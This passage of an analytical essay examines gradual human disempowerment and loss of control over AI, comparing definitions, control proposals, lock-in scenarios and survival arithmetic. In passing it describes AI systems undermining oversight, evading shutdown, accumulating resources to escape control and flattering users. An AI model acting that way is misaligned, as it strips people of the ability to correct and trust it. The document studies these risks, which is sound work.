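In the economy, a firm that replaces its staff with AI can undercut its competitors, so they do the same. Workers lose their wages and their power to strike. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) describe the change as hard to reverse because the firm cuts staff, stops practising how to handle exceptions and buys software designed for machine-made inputs. Going back costs more each year, even if the firm intended only a trial. Lost skills may also show hysteresis, as the lake does, and fail to return when automation falls to its earlier level.

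A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please voters. If AI also does the work of the police and the army, the government has less reason to fear voters. As AI produces more of what people read and watch, ideas that favour handing more decisions to AI can spread even if they harm the people who adopt them.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a simple model of how one person's reliance on an AI can grow. In each round, the person follows the AI's advice with probability ε and otherwise acts as they would have anyway. ε rises with use and falls with disuse. If ε starts at 10% and each month of use closes a tenth of the gap to 100%, it reaches 75% after a year. If the person then stops asking and ε loses a tenth of its value each month, it falls to 21% after another year. The person can therefore recover, but someone who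 follows the AI's advice three times out of four may also ask it whether to stop. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, so it may overstate the AI's influence.

People could try to regain influence in each of the three domains, but the remedy in one depends on the others.

| Domain | Possible remedy | What the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Tax AI companies and share the money, or require human workers | A government that answers to voters |
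| Politics | Vote, protest or strike | Reliable information, an income and work that others need |
| Culture | Pay for news, art and schools that serve people | Money, and laws that protect independent voices |

If people lose influence in only one of the three domains, they can use the other two to get it back, but if they have lost it in all three, regaining it in any one depends on first regaining it in another.

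A group of similar organisations can also lose the ability to take work back from AI, one handover at a time. Suppose ten public agencies do similar work, and an agency that has handed its work to AI can take it back only by borrowing experienced staff from three agencies that still do it themselves. After seven handovers, three agencies can still lend staff, so all seven can take their work back, one after another. After the eighth, only two can lend staff, and none of the eight can ever take its work back. All ten may be providing excellent service at that moment, and an official who asked would learn that agencies had reversed earlier handovers.

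*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible self-sustaining end state, set around 2049. As institutions lose the ability to deliberate, they delegate more, which weakens that ability further, while people go on voting and passing budgets. Like Kulveit's scenario, this is an argument from incentives, and nobody has measured how strong the feedback is.

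### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the loss worse, when in reality people also resist. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for limits on AI. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so they are unlikely to lose influence in the same way at the same time. As with the agencies, a country that had kept its skills might help others recover theirs.

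Resistance acts like the correction u in the broomstick equation, and it fails if it is too weak or too late. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and co-authors expect an AI-run security apparatus to be able to contain a revolt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, also notes that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures if their rivals don't. It adds that major laws usually take years, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Some resistance seems very likely, but it is much less clear whether it would be enough.

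In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, AI risk researcher Tom Davidson points out that people would still own capital after they stopped earning wages. Governments could also tax any income that AIs earned. If AIs earned 80% of all income, for example, a 50% tax on their earnings would raise people's share from 20% to 60%. Davidson expects a few people to end up with most of the wealth and power, but doubts that they would lose it too. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies number only in the dozens, and if their AIs were honest, the AIs would warn them in time to cooperate. Davidson guesses that if the alignment problem is solved, everyone losing power is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

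Defenders of the scenario reply that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them, and that someone can hold formal power without real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in them. Critics answer that kings fought to keep their power, and that Charles I was beheaded and James II overthrown. The example partly supports both sides, because the kings saw what was happening and resisted it but still lost.

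Davidson also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. This works only if the problem becomes visible before the point of no return, and in the case of the eighth agency it does not. In Davidson's own attempt at the strongest case for the scenario, people could also miss the problem because they prefer AIs that flatter them to AIs that warn them, and companies supply what they prefer. Davidson found this version more convincing than expected, but still not a major threat. If it happened, people would lack the early understanding that a later response depends on.

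The two sides also disagree about whether handing over decisions to AI is bad. Davidson thinks refusing could be a grave mistake, because a well-aligned AI might make better decisions than selfish and poorly informed people.

### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition covers both sides of the point of no return, because control can still be regained in the first case. Gruetzemacher uses the same distinction in a response framework, and adds that the impossible cases would last indefinitely but would not always lead to extinction.

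The report concentrates on *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and treats *passive* loss, through over-reliance on AI, separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both when there is no clear path to regaining control. Passive loss can occur without any of the abilities that safety testers look for, such as deceiving people or evading shutdown.

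Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, distinguish three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* causes less than about $1.4 billion of damage, *bounded* loss of control causes more but people can still contain it, and *strict* loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. The degrees come from a review of 130 works, which contained 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their cost.

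They place these 12 scenarios on a graph of severity against persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. But they use the same cost estimate for both, so the graph cannot show a loss that does little visible damage and lasts forever. Gradual disempowerment could be such a loss, but they leave it out of their study as too uncertain. A similar scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a top level at which corrections no longer work. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually.

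Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature never says what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Somebody in control must be able to

- set goals and change them later;
- observe what is happening, decide what to do and act on the decision;
- respond to disturbances with enough force and variety;
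- keep the parts of the system working towards compatible goals.

For the broomstick, the third requirement includes U being larger than D. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if automated systems disrupt the food supply. Control also depends on whose goals we consider, so a minister may keep control that voters have lost.

The definitions give different answers for events described earlier.

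| | PocketOS deletion | July attack on Hugging Face | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No, because OpenAI could stop the agents | Passive loss, treated separately |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No | No | Yes, once there is no clear way back |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Probably deviation | Out of scope |
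| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for PocketOS | Yes, for both companies in part | Yes |

The broadest definition of loss of control covers gradual disempowerment, but it also covers much that people can easily correct. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that losses of control in their sense have long existed.

Their first requirement helps answer Davidson's question about handing decisions to a well-aligned AI. People who do so still have control if the AI would act differently after they changed their minds, but they have lost it if the AI gives them what they wanted when they set it up and nobody can change that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Such a state is outside the recoverable region.

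### A loss that has not happened yet

Stix and colleagues call loss of control *suspended* if it will happen but has not happened yet. The term covers two situations that need different responses. In the first, an AI is accumulating resources that it will later use to escape control. If no available action can prevent this, the present state breaks no constraint but lies outside the viability kernel, like the lake that is still clear at x = 0.6. In the second, safeguards are restraining a dangerous AI. That state is inside the kernel if people can keep the safeguards working indefinitely, as an upright broomstick is while someone can keep balancing it.

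Stix and colleagues recommend keeping the loss suspended forever. This is possible only in the second situation, and they acknowledge that people may not know whether a loss is suspended, or why. A year without incident would look the same in both situations.

### Keeping irreversible decisions away from AI

Shu and Wei propose defining AI safety as control over irreversibility. They call a decision irreversible if reversing it would probably have very high physical, legal, financial or political costs. They would set three boundaries. AI may not carry out irreversible decisions by itself. It may not directly control critical resources, such as weapons, power supplies or large computing clusters. And its authority to expand its own abilities and permissions may not grow faster than a rate ε set by outsiders.

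One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to prove an AI is always right. Low error rates alone would not be enough, because even a tiny risk per action adds up over millions of actions.

Shu and Wei also present a theorem that, within these boundaries, some human institution will always have more control than any AI, but their proof does not establish this. The third boundary limits how fast an AI's authority grows, but not how large it becomes. If it grows each year by 1% of today's level, it doubles in a century and keeps growing. The boundaries also do not limit reversible decisions, which count towards control in the paper's model. The last step of the proof considers only irreversible decisions, critical resources and self-expansion, over which the boundaries already give people the final say.

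A more practical difficulty is that the proposal classifies decisions one at a time. Each of the first seven agencies could easily reverse its handover, so none of those decisions counts as irreversible. The eighth counts as irreversible, but only because of the seven before it. To recognise this, an official would have to know which combinations of handovers can still be reversed, which requires knowing the recoverable region.

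Shu and Wei describe organisations that first let AI make recommendations, then take low-risk actions, then handle exceptions. Each step brings an obvious gain and a small, diffuse loss of control. They also warn that a person who approves an AI's proposals under time pressure may have no real control. But their definition does not account for how these small losses accumulate, and an AI whose every proposal gets a hurried approval would still formally stay within the first boundary.

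Requiring human approval can also do harm. Shu and Wei's list of irreversible decisions includes shutting down critical infrastructure. If a power grid were failing within seconds, waiting for a person could cause the damage the rule was meant to prevent. The proposal is useful as a list of powers that nobody should hand over casually, but Shu and Wei acknowledge they have not yet calibrated their model with data.

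### How a loss could become permanent

Economists use "lock-in" for choices that become expensive to reverse. The railways of the United States once had more than twenty incompatible gauges, as Jedlička recounts, and eventually replaced them with one standard despite the cost.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers a much stronger form, in which AI keeps particular values or rulers in place indefinitely. Until now, rulers have died, their successors have wanted different things, and officials have interpreted orders in their own way. A government with highly capable AI could store a detailed digital record of its founders' values for AI systems to consult on every new question. Its AI officials and soldiers would not age, and the government could check that they still followed the recorded values.

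The record can be copied without the corruption that repeated training causes in models. If each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a particular digit wrong, a majority vote gets it wrong about three times in a million. Finnveden and co-authors argue that a dominant institution built this way could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

This argument is about what may be technically possible, and it holds only if the institution has no rival strong enough to overthrow it and its builders know how to make AI reliably pursue the values they choose. Solving the alignment problem would therefore remove one danger but make lock-in easier. Davidson's expectation that a few people would keep their power is less reassuring, because they might be able to keep it forever, in which case everyone else's loss would be as irreversible as if an AI had taken over.

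### Survival when the risk falls

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is itself an absorbing state. A civilisation under permanent tyranny can still change from day to day, but it never leaves the set of bad states, so the whole set is absorbing. By Ord's definition, the catastrophe happens at the point of no return, when the potential is lost, though people might not notice any harm until much later.

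As with the repeated faults in the Markov chain, a yearly risk that never falls makes eventual catastrophe certain. With a 0.1% yearly risk, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A risk that starts ten times higher, at 1% a year, but halves every decade does not make catastrophe certain.

| Years | Survival with a steady 0.1% risk | Survival with a 1% risk that halves each decade |
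|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 81.8% |
| 200 | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 81.8% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 81.8% |

In the second case, the yearly risks add up to 10% in the first decade, and that sum halves every decade after. The total never exceeds 20%, which leaves about an 82% chance of surviving forever. Both sets of numbers are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk. They show that a civilisation can be in much greater danger at first and still have far better long-term prospects, provided it becomes safer quickly.

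The chance of survival depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If the 1% annual risk halves every century instead of every decade, the chance of surviving forever is only about 13%. If the risk is instead 1% divided by the number of the year, so 0.5% in the second year and 0.1% in the tenth, catastrophe is still certain eventually, but the chance of surviving a million years is about 87%.

Stix and colleagues argue that once an AI has the means to cause loss of control, society should expect to lose control eventually unless the chance of a trigger in each deployment is zero. This follows if the chance stays the same, but if it falls fast enough, society may never lose control even if the chance never reaches zero. Ord calls a condition in which the risk is low and stays low *existential security*. Reaching it takes time, and in the second column about three-quarters of the total risk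 comes in the first 20 years. A first critical try with AI would concentrate the risk even more.

### The case that societies recover

Societies have recovered from terrible losses. Europe's population grew back after the Black Death, and Germany and Japan became prosperous democracies within decades of the Second World War. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people will have time to correct mistakes with AI too. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly, and people to remain in control.

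They recommend policies that build *resilience*, the ability to limit harm when it occurs and recover from it, over keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which could concentrate power and create single points of failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar weakness in the present market, where many services depend on a few models and one fault could affect them all. Resilience is also useful when people disagree about which dangers are real. A hospital that can work without its computers is better prepared for a cyberattack, a software fault or a deliberate shutdown of the internet.

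The historical record is weaker evidence than it seems. In past recoveries, rulers needed people to work, fight and pay taxes, and Kulveit and co-authors expect AI to remove that need. Any society that can look back on its history has survived so far, so it would have a record of survival even if the risk had been high. The slow pace of gradual disempowerment gives people more time to act, but they may lose the skills they would need while they wait.

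### Why nobody can compute a society's kernel

A calculation could settle much of this disagreement, but nobody knows how to do it. The first obstacle is building a model. Researchers can fly an aircraft many times or compare hundreds of lakes, but they have only one world economy to study, and the relevant changes have not happened before.

People also react to predictions about them. Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. If experts announced that society was about to pass a point of no return, people might organise to prevent it, or give up and make it more likely. Either way, the announcement would change the system the experts had modelled.

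The list of controls is just as uncertain, because a strike or a ban works only if enough people take part. There is also no agreement on which states are acceptable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human agency from 0 to 1 but does not specify how that influence is distributed, so a world in which 100 people decide everything could get the same score as one in which everybody has a small say.

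People can still look for a small safe region without mapping the whole kernel. In the example of the ten agencies, a government could keep four of them working without AI, one more than recovery requires. It could also make one of the others take its work back from AI for a month each year. If staff borrowed from three agencies proved too few, the government would find out while it still had four to borrow from.
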